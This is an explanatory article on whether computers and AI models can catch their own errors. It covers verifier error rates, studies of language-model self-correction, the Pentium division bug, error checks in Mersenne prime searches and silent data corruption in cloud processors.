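# Can reasoning systems detect their own errors? Self-verification in computers and AI models

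## What does it mean for a system to check its own work?

In self-verification, the same system produces an answer and judges whether it is right. For example, someone who divides 8,633 by 89 and gets 97 can multiply 97 by 89 to check that the product is 8,633. Processors, programs and AI models can check their own output in similar ways. Fields that study such checks include fault-tolerant engineering, the theory of computation, machine learning and mathematical logic. They all face the problem that whatever made an answer wrong may also make the check pass.

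The generator is the system that produces an answer, and the verifier is the system that judges it. A person who does a division and then checks it by multiplying plays both roles. The verifier also needs a specification, which states what counts as a correct result. For whole-number division, the divisor times the quotient plus the remainder must equal the original number, and the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. The second condition is easy to forget. If someone divides 8,633 by 89 and gets "96, remainder 89", the answer passes the multiplication test, since 96 × 89 + 89 is 8,633, but it is wrong because the remainder is as large as the divisor. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, allows for such gaps in a specification. It says a system may fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not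 describe what people wanted from it.

Suppose a pupil has learned that 7 × 8 is 54. This wrong entry in the pupil's times table is a fault, a defect that can produce wrong results. It stays dormant until a problem requires 7 × 8. When dividing 54 by 8, the pupil answers 7. This is an error, a wrong result (the correct answer is 6, remainder 6). The pupil then checks this by multiplying 7 by 8, gets 54 and marks the answer correct. The check passes because the generator and the verifier make the same error, which is called a shared error.

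A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes this way before its final answer. If a user then asks whether that answer is right, the model generates its reply by the same process. In an external check, the result comes from something other than the model, such as a calculator, a set of tests or a proof checker.

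### Detecting, locating and correcting

Suppose the long division had come out at 87. Multiplying back gives 7,743, so something is wrong. That is detection. Finding the line of the working that went astray is location, and getting to 97 is correction. (Division is generous here: the product falls short by 890, which is ten times the divisor, so the quotient must be ten too low. Few checks leave such a good clue.)

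Engineers have long treated error detection, diagnosis and recovery as separate jobs. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, detection raises a signal, diagnosis identifies the location and type of the cause, and recovery brings the system to a state without detected errors, such as one it saved before the error occurred. A system can also correct an error without detecting it. For example, a machine that runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority output still produces the right result when one copy fails. But the vote hides that failure, so the bad copy may go unrepaired until a second one fails and the majority can be wrong.

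Research on language models often calls all of this self-correction, meaning a model's revision of its own answer. This one name can mislead, because a score can improve after revision for at least two reasons. The model may have found its mistake, or it may just have had a second try. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, think that many reported gains come from the second try. Experiments also show that models can fix mistakes without being good at finding them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, found that models were poor at locating mistakes but could fix them when given the location. In a small test by Li (2026), reported in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, one older model flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong answers but corrected 43 on a second attempt.

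### Four kinds of check

The errors a check can catch depend largely on what the check shares with the original computation. It may share the machine, the method, or the facts and assumptions the computation started from. The four kinds of check below are ordered roughly from the most sharing to the least.

The simplest check is to repeat the computation. This catches errors that do not recur, such as a misread digit or a passing disturbance in a circuit, but misses those that do. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They write that channels of identical design are good enough against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Running the work again from a saved state can also get past design faults that appear only under rare conditions, but only separate designs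 help against a design fault that appears every time.

A checker can also reach the answer by a different method on the same machine. For example, it can check a division by repeated subtraction. This would help the pupil with the bad times table, because subtracting 8 from 54 six times leaves 6 without using the table. A different layout of long division would not help, because the pupil would still look up the same wrong entry. The second method has to avoid the fault, which a different method may not do, and the person choosing it usually does not know where the fault lies.

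Multiplying back belongs to another kind of check, which ignores how the answer was produced and tests a property that every right answer must have. Such a check may use quite different parts of the machine from the original calculation, which is why multiplying back could expose the faulty divider in Intel's Pentium processor of the 1990s. Some properties make weaker tests than others because many wrong answers also have them. The old schoolroom test of casting out nines compares remainders on division by nine, which can be found by adding digits. For 97 × 89 = 8,633, the remainders are 7, 8 and 2, and the answer passes because 7 × 8 = 56 also leaves 2. But the test also passes if 97 is replaced by 79, because swapping two digits doesn't change their sum.

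Some tasks have no property that is easy to check. A Sudoku solution is far easier to check than to find, whereas checking a remembered fact takes much the same knowledge as remembering it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast between the tasks they tested in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Checking can also be harder than doing the task. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

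The remaining option is to have something independent check the work. Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine in 1834, held that the surest check on a computation was to have "separate and independent computers" repeat it (computers were then people), and that the check was more decisive still if they used different methods. But checkers may be only partly independent. Two pupils who learned from the same misprinted table will agree on 54. In the later taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanism in use cannot tell apart. Language models seem to have a similar problem, since *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that they pass their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

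An independent check also relies on a trusted base, meaning the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for its verdict to count. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has a small core that certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. As with the forgotten remainder clause, though in a much stricter setting, the core cannot check whether the statement captures the problem that somebody meant to solve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes this point.

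### How much a passed check is worth

Two rates describe how a verifier errs. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong answers that it passes as right. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of right answers that it marks as wrong. Write *p* for the share of the generator's answers that are right before any check. Then a share *p*(1 − *r*) of all answers is right and passes, a share (1 − *p*)*a* is wrong and passes, and the accuracy of the accepted answers is

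*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, so accuracy without a check is 80%. A verifier with *r* = 0.05 passes 760 of the right answers. If *a* is 0.4, it also passes 80 of the 200 wrong ones, and 760/840 of the accepted answers are right, or about 90.5%. If *a* is 0.8, it passes 160 wrong answers, and accuracy is 760/920, or only about 82.6%. The table adds three variations.

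| Right before the check (*p*) | False rejection (*r*) | False acceptance (*a*) | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5% | 40% | 90.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% | 82.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 5% | 95% | 80.0% | 20% |
| 80% | 30% | 40% | 87.5% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% | 37.3% | 98% |

The last column matters for correction. In the second row, half of the rejected answers were right, so a system that rewrites every answer it rejects risks spoiling a correct one half the time. The last row shows a hard task, where most of the answers the verifier passes are wrong even though it is exactly as good as in the first row.

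The third row shows a check that achieves nothing, and a little algebra gives the general condition. The check helps if the accuracy of accepted answers exceeds *p*. Dividing both sides by *p* and clearing the fraction leaves 1 − *r* > *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*) from both sides gives (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) > (1 − *p*)*a*, and so, as long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the condition is

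*a* + *r* < 1

The difficulty of the task, reflected in *p*, affects how much a check helps but not whether it helps. When *a* + *r* = 1, the verifier passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, as a coin flip would. Above 1, it passes wrong answers more often than right ones, so reversing its verdicts would give better results. Gupta and Joshi use the same quantity, 1 − *a* − *r*, which statisticians call Youden's index, to measure how much signal a verifier gives a model in training.

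Shared errors raise *a*, the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier misses every error it shares with the generator but catches nine in ten of the others. If *s* is the shared fraction of the wrong answers, then *a* = *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). When *a* is 0.4, a third of the errors are shared, and when *a* is 0.8, seven-ninths are. More careful checking can reduce the 0.1, but it cannot bring *a* below *s*. The model is crude, since real errors are not simply shared or unshared, but it shows why a diligent verifier can still accept many wrong answers.

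Language models can be poor at detecting their own errors. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports how two models judged their own answers to 500 mathematics problems. The larger model got 385 right and accepted all of them, but it also accepted 100 of its 115 wrong answers. Keeping only the accepted answers therefore raises its accuracy from 77% to just 79.4%. The smaller model got only 295 right and accepted 266 of those, but it accepted just 70 of its 205 wrong answers, so the same filtering raises its accuracy from 59% to 79.2%. After filtering, the two models have nearly the same accuracy, but the smaller one has far fewer answers left (336 against 485).

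Lu and colleagues call the difference between the accuracy of accepted answers and *p* the verifier gain. In the worked example, it is 10.5 points when *a* = 0.4 and 2.6 points when *a* = 0.8. They use it to predict the improvement when a generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. The prediction tracked measured improvement better with ten attempts than with three. The rate *a* is specific to a verifier, a generator and a set of tasks, so it may not hold when any of these changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that accepted 32% of a weak generator's wrong answers and 83% of a strong generator's.

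### Sutton's verification principle

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a short essay, *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), that a machine can build up and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". This gives self-verification a much larger role than filtering answers. He reasoned that if a system cannot tell whether it is working properly, people have to check and repair it, so it can never grow beyond what they can monitor and understand.

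Sutton's main example of success is search. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could judge moves for itself by following each one through a tree of replies. But Sutton noted that it could not search to the end of the game or assess the human-tuned formula it used to score positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon could also improve its own scoring. By contrast, the large hand-built databases of the time might contain the statement that birds have wings, but they had no way to check whether it was true. In a companion note from the day before, Sutton (2001) conceded that such verification is a lot to ask. "There is a book on the table" takes a second to say, but even a partial account of how to verify it involves the sights and sensations of picking the book up.

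Sutton has since applied the argument to generative AI in a 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery". He described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and argued that models which only imitate their training material lack the evaluation. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he exempted systems with a built-in check, including AlphaProof, which works on formal mathematical proofs, and the programming tool Claude Code. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) objects that these exceptions undo much of his verdict on language models, since some of the exempted systems are built on language models. The objection seems fair up to a point, though Sutton was criticizing models without built-in checks.

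The exceptions also show that the word "itself" is ambiguous. It could mean only that no person has to step in, or that the system's own judgement must suffice. Under the first meaning, a system with a proof checker attached verifies its own knowledge, and Sutton's examples support him well. They support him much less under the second, because in nearly all of them the rules of a game, a formal logic or a running program determine what is correct. A proof checker's verdict does not come from the model that wrote the proof, and a program passes or fails its tests whatever its author believes. The second, stricter meaning matters when a processor tests its own divider or a language model marks its own answer.

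## How can a program find a fault in the processor it runs on?

A program has to check its processor using that same processor. This can still work if the check uses a working part of the chip, or if it uses the faulty part on different numbers. The Pentium's division fault of 1994 could be detected in the first way, and the search for very large primes has produced good examples of the second.

### How Nicely found the Pentium fault

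Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, wrote a program to add up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The sum (1/3 + 1/5) + (1/5 + 1/7) + (1/11 + 1/13) and so on approaches a limit called Brun's constant, which mathematicians know only approximately. Nicely did not trust personal computers, so he built in checks, which he described in *Enumeration to 1e14 of the twin primes and Brun's constant* (1995). His program counted the primes as it went so that he could compare the count with published values. It also computed each reciprocal in two ways. One used the floating-point unit, the part of the processor that handles numbers with fractional parts, and gave 19 digits. The other used a software package for long whole-number arithmetic and at first gave 26 decimals.

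In March 1994 he added a Pentium to a group of older Intel 486 machines. On 13 June the count of primes below 20 trillion came out wrong. He spent the summer looking for mistakes in his code and found real bugs in his compiler, which for a while seemed to explain the wrong count. In September he started again from zero, running each range of numbers on two machines, and on 4 October the sums from the Pentium and a 486 disagreed. He repeatedly halved the range until he traced the difference to one pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, whose reciprocals the Pentium calculated incorrectly.

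Comparing the two methods on the Pentium had not revealed the fault. Their sums differed, but by less than the rounding error Nicely expected. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) explains that the high-precision results were also slightly wrong, because the whole-number package still used floating-point arithmetic in places. Both methods therefore relied on some of the same faulty hardware, which the 486 did not have.

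He still had to show that the processor caused the error. The same error appeared in a different programming language, in a spreadsheet and on two other Pentiums, and it disappeared when he switched off the floating-point unit. The wrong prime count in June probably came from the remainder instruction, which uses the same divider. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests that May or June and was preparing a corrected chip, but it had not told its customers. It eventually offered to replace every faulty chip and took a charge of $475 million.

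### Five missing table entries

The Pentium does long division in base 4, using a method called SRT after its inventors, Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. At each step, the chip picks a quotient digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, subtracts that multiple of the divisor from the partial remainder, and multiplies the result by 4. Because digits can be negative, a later digit can make up for one that was slightly too large. The chip can therefore pick each digit from a lookup table, using only the first few bits of the partial remainder and the divisor. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, traced the fault to five entries in this table that held 0 instead of 2.

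Suppose the divisor is just under 1.5 and the partial remainder is close to 4. The correct quotient digit is 2, so the chip should subtract 3, leaving 1, and multiply by 4 to get 4 for the next step. With a 0 in the table, it subtracts nothing and multiplies 4 by 4 to get 16. The register only holds values from −8 up to 8, so 16 wraps round to 0, and the division continues with a remainder of about 0 instead of 4.

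Intel blamed a script that had dropped the five entries while copying the table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the chip's circuitry under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries follow a boundary that somebody had shifted the wrong way, so Shirriff thinks the mistake was mathematical. That seems more likely than a copying error, which would be unlikely to drop entries along such a boundary.

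Five of the table's 2,048 entries are wrong, but a division reaches them only after a rare build-up of carried bits. According to Pratt, the fault affects about one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions, and about one in 40 billion in single precision, which keeps fewer digits. Pratt also pointed out that if designers believe no division can reach a table entry, they will not write a test for it, so a suite that covers everything they think reachable will miss this kind of mistake. Edelman, who analysed the fault mathematically, warned against concluding from it that SRT division is too complicated to test.

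Intel and IBM disagreed about how often the fault would affect users. Intel estimated that an average user would meet it once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested every few days. Real data are not random, and Pratt showed how much the error rate can depend on the data. He started with only the number 1 and built a pool of numbers through random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Twelve of the first 50 million divisions gave wrong answers, or about one in 4 million, and two of those answers later caused errors in some 1,700 other results. With small whole numbers each reduced by a millionth, as in 4.999999/14.999999, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth.

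Still, Nicely noted that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without anyone else noticing the fault. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that the large set of tests the company runs on every version of Mathematica, its mathematics software, never triggered the fault by chance. This evidence favours Intel's view that the fault would rarely affect ordinary use, but it also means that a program could pass many tests on a faulty Pentium.

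### Multiplying back

Tim Coe, an engineer who designed floating-point circuits, found the most famous division that the Pentium got wrong, although he did not own a Pentium. Andreas Kaiser, in Germany, had computed about 25 billion random reciprocals on one and posted the 23 that failed. Coe recounted in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* that he wrote these numbers out in binary, worked out how the divider must operate and predicted that 4195835/3145727 would fail badly. He then drove to a computer shop and tried it on a demonstration machine.

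| | Correct | Faulty Pentium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4195835 / 3145727 | 1.333820449 | 1.333739069 |
| Quotient × 3145727 | 4195835 | 4195579 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 256 |

Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, put the error at one part in about 16,000. The shortfall of exactly 256 also fits the explanation that the register loses 4. The dividend is a little over 2²², and at the start one unit in the register stands for 2²². The fault occurs at the ninth step, after eight multiplications by 4, so losing 4 from the register takes 4 × 2²² / 4⁸ = 256 from the dividend.

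A program running on the Pentium can detect the error in this way because the chip's multiplier works correctly and does not use the division table. Repeating the division would not help, since the same two numbers always give the same wrong quotient. Doubling both numbers first would not help either, because the fault depends on their leading bits and not on their scale. In *Pentium Floating Point Division Bug*, Moler gave users of the mathematics program MATLAB a short test based on Coe's pair. The test computes *x* − (*x*/*y*) × *y* and checks whether the result is close to zero.

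The check must allow a small residue because even a correct quotient is rounded, so it misses the smallest errors. The fault can occur at any step from the ninth on, and Pratt estimated that his count had missed some 600 errors in the last two steps because they looked like ordinary rounding. The test also works only if the faulty circuit performs the division. Nicely told users to turn off compiler optimization before running it, and Mathematica often gave the right answer to Coe's problem because it rearranged the expression before evaluating it.

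### Repairing the quotient

Cleve Moler of MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, at first considered making this check after every division and redoing the bad ones in software. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* explains why he dropped the idea. The fault can occur only if the divisor lies in one of five narrow bands, so a program can test the divisor first and avoid bad divisions. Coe, Mathisen and Moler announced this approach on the Internet in *A New Hardware/Software Pentium FDIV Workaround*.

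If the divisor is in a dangerous band, the program multiplies both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. In Coe's example, it divides 3933595.3125 by 2949119.0625, which gives the same quotient with a divisor outside the dangerous bands. Moler had first proposed 3/4, but that moves a divisor just under 1.5 to just under 1.125, which is in another dangerous band. The chip does the scaled division with extra digits, so rounding the result gives exactly what a chip without the fault would give. Nicely estimated that this would reduce a program's speed by perhaps 20%. Switching off the floating-point unit could make it five or ten times slower.

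A dangerous divisor has a run of 1s at certain places in its binary form. Coe concluded from experiments with his model of the divider that a failure needed eight 1s in a row. But he and the others working on the patch, who by then included Intel's engineers, wanted a proof based on the design. Coe and Peter Tang of Argonne Laboratory proved that six were necessary. Coe later constructed a failing division that lacked one of the eight 1s, so a test for all eight would have missed some bad divisions.

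Multiplying the quotient by the divisor checks a division without requiring knowledge of which numbers trigger the fault. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposes making this sort of protection permanent by building program checkers and correctors into processors and software. A checker tests each result as the machine produces it, and a corrector replaces a wrong result with a right one. The paper specifies both for multiplication and division, to handle errors that arise for any reason during a chip's life. Multiplication is included because the check on division depends on it. The 15/16 trick shows how a corrector can work. It gets the right quotient from a faulty divider by dividing different numbers that have the same quotient, though it relies on knowing which numbers are safe.

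These checks take time, and many use random numbers, which the program must also generate. In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum suggested that real-time systems generate and store the random bits in advance.

Nicely continued to run every computation twice. The duplicate runs exposed two defective memory chips that the machine's parity checks had not reported, and a disk failure that had produced a large amount of wrong but plausible data. He advised others to do the same for any important computation that has no simple check, preferably on two different kinds of system. This doubles the work, which is a serious drawback when a single run is very long.

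### Checking a long run of squarings

A Mersenne prime is a prime of the form 2^*p* − 1, such as 127 = 2⁷ − 1. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) uses a program called Prime95 to look for large ones on volunteers' computers. The project's traditional method, the Lucas–Lehmer test, starts from 4 and repeatedly squares and subtracts 2, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. For 127 the values are 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, and the final 0 shows that 127 is prime. Testing a large candidate takes tens of millions of squarings of numbers with millions of digits, and one wrong digit makes every later value wrong.

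Prime95 squares these numbers using a floating-point fast Fourier transform (FFT). The results should be very close to whole numbers, so a result about halfway between two whole numbers suggests an error. Such checks miss some errors. In the early 2000s, GIMPS estimated that 1.8% of the runs in which the program had detected no errors had still produced wrong results.

In August 2017 a user of the project's discussion forum proposed a better test, described in Prime-Wiki's *Jacobi error checking*. If *s* is one value in the sequence, the next is *t* = *s*² − 2, so *t* + 2 is the square *s*², and *t* − 2 = (*s* − 2)(*s* + 2). Multiplying a number by a square does not change whether it is a square. So if *s* + 2 is a square and *s* − 2 is not, *t* − 2 is not a square either, and because *t* + 2 is a square, the same holds for every later value. In the run for 127, the second value gives 14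 − 2 = 12, which is not a square modulo 127, so no later value minus 2 should be a square. The Jacobi symbol, which here is either 1 or −1, extends this test to numbers not known to be prime. On a correct run the symbol of *s* − 2 stays at −1.

Suppose that 67 comes out as 66. The next value is then 36. Subtracting 2 gives 34, which is a square modulo 127 (62² leaves 34), so the check catches the error. If 67 comes out as 68 instead, the next value is 50, and subtracting 2 gives 48, which is not a square, so the check misses the error. It misses roughly half of all errors. Repeating the check later does not help, because the same algebra keeps the symbol constant on both correct and incorrect runs. GIMPS added the check to version 29.3 of Prime95. The check takes about 30 seconds and runs twice a day, and the program keeps two saved states that have passed it.

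### The Gerbicz check

Also in August 2017, Robert Gerbicz proposed a much stronger check. It does not work for the Lucas–Lehmer test, because subtracting 2 at every step breaks the pattern it relies on. It works for tests that only square. One such test uses a theorem of Fermat's, by which 3¹²⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 127 if 127 is prime. Then 3¹²⁸ leaves 9, and since 128 = 2⁷, the program can start from 3 and square seven times:

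3, 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124, 9

The last value is 9, so 127 passes. (A few composite numbers also pass tests of this kind, so a candidate that does so still needs a full proof.)

To check the squarings, the program keeps a running product of every *L*th value, in the notation of Prime-Wiki's *Gerbicz error checking*. With *L* = 2, the running products modulo 127 are as follows.

| Squarings done | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
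| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 3 | 81 | 71 | 124 |
| Running product | 3 | 116 | 108 | 57 |

The second product, 116, is 3 × 81. Squaring it twice squares each factor twice, which moves each factor two places along the sequence, so 3 becomes 81 and 81 becomes 71. Multiplying by the starting value, 3, restores the missing factor and gives 3 × 81 × 71, which is the third product, 108. So 3 × 116⁴ must leave a remainder of 108, and it does.

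If 84 comes out as 85, the next value becomes 113 instead of 71, and the third product becomes 116 × 113, which leaves 27. But 3 × 116⁴ still leaves 108, so the check fails. If the program skips that check, the fourth product comes out as 23, whereas 3 × 27⁴ leaves 92. The later check still catches the error because each product contains all the saved values before it.

This means the method adds little computation. Gerbicz originally set *L* to 2,000, so the program updates the product every 2,000 squarings but checks it only once every 2,000 updates, or every 4 million squarings. Each check takes 2,000 squarings. The updates and the checks therefore each add about one operation per 2,000 squarings, or 0.1% in total. Checking every product would more than double the running time.

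When a check passes, the program saves the current value. When a check fails, the program goes back to the last value that passed and repeats the squarings since then. If it keeps going back to the same value, say 100 times, it restarts the whole test. If the error is in the check itself, the program rejects a correct value and only has to repeat some work.

The check always catches a single error that makes a saved value wrong. Each error puts the two sides of the check out by some factor, so several errors can go undetected only if their factors multiply to 1, which is extremely unlikely for numbers of this size. The check would also pass if 84 came out as 43, which is −84 modulo 127, but this would do no harm because both numbers have the same square modulo 127. The check uses the same multiplier as the test but on different numbers, so a fault that affects only rare operands is unlikely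 to produce matching errors on both sides.

Other errors get through. In the example, the seventh squaring comes after the last product, so if 124² came out as 10 rather than 9, the program would call 127 composite and no check would fail. In a real run, up to *L* squarings at the end go unchecked. The check can also miss a wrong starting value. If the program starts from 5 instead of 3 and also uses 5 in the check, the first three products are 5, 77 and 126, and the check passes because 5 × 77⁴ also leaves 126. But the run ends at 25, so a program expecting 9 again calls 127 composite. A wrong formula can pass as well. If the program divides by 125 throughout instead of 127, it does every squaring correctly but tests the wrong number. The second and third products are then 118 and 78, and the check passes because 3 × 118⁴ also leaves 78.

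Gerbicz designed the check to catch accidental errors, but *On the Gerbicz error check* considers someone who submits made-up values chosen to pass it. The remedy is to raise each saved value to a small random power, chosen after submission, so that nobody can arrange for the products to match.

### Prime95 as a hardware test

The final comparison can be faulty too. GIMPS received a false report of a prime, its first in seven and a half years. While tightening its safeguards, the project found a bug in Prime95's test for a final zero. Corrupted data can turn into the special value "not a number", which the compiler treated as equal to zero. A corrupted run would then appear to have found a prime. The new version tested for this value and checked at every step whether the data had turned to zeros.

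Prime95 keeps the floating-point unit busy and can recognize a small error, so people who have no interest in primes also use it to test their machines. Its "torture test" runs squarings with known results and reports any mismatch. According to the program's release notes, version 21 added a welcome screen for people who only wanted to stress their machines, along with smaller FFTs that fit in the processor's cache and may make it run hotter. Version 23.6 offered three kinds of test. One was designed for the greatest load on the floating-point unit, another for the greatest heat and power use, and the third used a lot of memory to catch errors tied to particular addresses. A failure shows that something in the machine is wrong, but the cause could be a defective processor, bad memory, poor cooling or a chip that its owner has set to run too fast.

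Prime95 has also exposed a fault in a processor's design. In January 2016 Intel confirmed that its sixth-generation Core processors, known as Skylake, could hang under certain complex workloads such as those in Prime95, and it issued a fix through firmware updates. Users could detect the fault without an arithmetic check because their computers froze.

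## Why do some defective processors pass their own tests?

The Pentium's fault was in its design, so every chip of that version had it, and one well-chosen division could reveal it in any of them. Manufacturing defects differ from chip to chip. Cloud companies, which run hundreds of thousands of processors, have found that a small share sometimes compute wrong results, even though the manufacturers had tested them. A test can miss such a defect if it never creates the conditions in which the chip goes wrong, or if it compares the wrong result with another result that is wrong in the same way.

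### Wrong results without an alarm

In silent data corruption, a program finishes normally but produces a wrong result, and the error leaves no trace in the logs. Software engineers usually assume that a processor either works or crashes. A crash ends the program and the machine records it, so someone can investigate.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook. A program that decompressed stored files first computed each file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, the program sometimes computed a size of zero for files that had contents, so those files went missing from a database. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. Engineers eventually traced the problem to core 59 of its processor. (A core is a unit that runs its own stream of instructions, and a server processor can have dozens.) This core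 correctly computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142, but for 1.1⁵³ it always gave 0 instead of 156. Some of its errors were less obvious, such as 32,809 for 1.1¹⁰⁷ instead of 26,854.

Cosmic rays can also flip a bit in a processor without raising an alarm. But the particle does not damage the chip, so the same calculation will almost certainly come out right the next time, whereas a defective chip keeps making errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of processors at Google that were already known to corrupt data. The median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every seven weeks. Dixit and colleagues cite an IBM design target of 114 silent corruptions from radiation per billion hours, or about one every thousand years.

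The usual protections for stored data do not help much here. A checksum is a short number computed from a piece of data, and computing it again later shows whether the data has changed. If a processor gets a bank balance wrong and then computes the checksum of the wrong balance, the two will match. The checksum itself can also be wrong. At Alibaba Cloud, a storage program kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksums. After weeks of debugging, the engineers found that the data was good and that a processor sometimes miscalculated the checksums.

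### How many processors are defective?

*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. The same year, Facebook, now Meta, reported finding hundreds of faulty processors after testing hundreds of thousands of machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reported that 3.61 in every 10,000 processors corrupted data, based on tests of over one million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months. Mitra and colleagues later estimated the rate at Google to be about one in 1,000.

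These figures depend on the tests as well as on the chips. Alibaba's rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs, and Google's from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven platforms. Google treats its numbers as a lower bound because better tests would probably find more. Alibaba also found faulty processors that its standard tests could not detect.

Alibaba and Google report different results from testing before deployment, but they also counted defects differently. At Alibaba, 90% of the faulty processors failed a test before they went into service. That figure is a share of the processors that failed its tests, so it leaves out any defective ones that never failed. On one large Google platform, a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Google counted every machine it found to have a defective chip, including chips that crashed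 rather than corrupting data. Tests after deployment found another 29%, investigations of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks built into users' software found the last 10%. On Google's count, then, most of the defective machines got past the tests and were found in other ways.

### What a test has to recreate

Signals in a processor must get through a chain of circuits before the next tick of the clock. A weak transistor can delay a signal so much that the circuit records the old value instead of the new one. Temperature, voltage and electrical noise affect the delay, and the numbers in the calculation determine whether the signal passes through the weak transistor. An instruction may therefore work for years on most numbers but fail on a few.

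Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors. On six of them, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One processor, which idled at about 45°C, failed a certain test only above 59°C, a temperature within its normal range. Several days of testing below 59°C produced no errors. Another processor failed a test only if a more demanding one had run just before and heated the chip. A third made fewer errors after the engineers updated their testing software, which puzzled them because the tests had not changed. The new version was more efficient and produced less heat, so it was worse at finding the defect.

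Some chips pass every factory test when new, then fail within weeks or months as a weak spot gets worse with use. Google returns fewer than a tenth of the chips it identifies as defective to their manufacturers, choosing those that seem most worth studying. Of the returned chips, 29% failed factory tests they had once passed. For another 36%, the manufacturer could not reproduce the problem, sometimes because it could not run the customer's full workload and sometimes because the chip was not defective.

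Factory tests are also short. Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes. The researchers estimate that about 5,000 chips per million pass with a defect of some kind, whereas the industry expects no more than 100 to 500.

### Encryption that undoes itself

Even a test that triggers the fault may fail to reveal it. Hochschild and colleagues describe a core that made a repeatable error in AES, a standard encryption method. The core could correctly decrypt data it had encrypted itself, but decrypting the same data on another machine produced gibberish.

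A simple cipher shows how a defective processor can pass its own test. Suppose the rule is to move each letter three places forward in the alphabet, so HELLO becomes KHOOR. A faulty core moves each letter four places and produces LIPPS. When it decrypts the message, it moves each letter four places back and gets HELLO. A healthy machine moves the letters three places back and gets IFMMP.

A round-trip test encrypts *x*, decrypts the result and checks that this gives *x* again. If both steps run on the same core, the test shows only that the core's decryption reverses its own encryption. The faulty core passes, as would a core that did not encrypt at all. The test does not check whether the encrypted text is the one the standard prescribes, which is the condition that matters. Similarly, the Gerbicz check passes a run that starts from the wrong number if the check uses that number too.

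Real ciphers can behave like the toy cipher. AES is often used to generate a stream of bits from the key and flip each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. Decryption flips the same bits back. If a core generates the same wrong stream both times, the two errors cancel. Testing more messages would not reveal the defect, because the core would recover every message correctly.

A test could instead compare the encrypted text with a stored answer from a healthy processor, or have another machine decrypt it. Until someone runs such a test, the faulty core can go on encrypting data that only it can read. If the company then scraps the core, it might lose its only means of reading that data.

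### Testing a whole fleet

A company can't keep its machines out of service for long, so it has to fit tests around their work. Dixit and colleagues list three ways to do this. Engineers can test a machine when it is already out of service for maintenance, take it out on a regular schedule, or run very small tests alongside its normal work. A later paper from Meta, *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022), compared in-service and out-of-service tests. Within 15 days, the small in-service tests found 70% of the faults that the out-of-service tests took about six months to find. The out-of-service tests were still necessary because they found faults that the small ones missed. Small tests can run often on every machine, but they have less time to bring about rare conditions.

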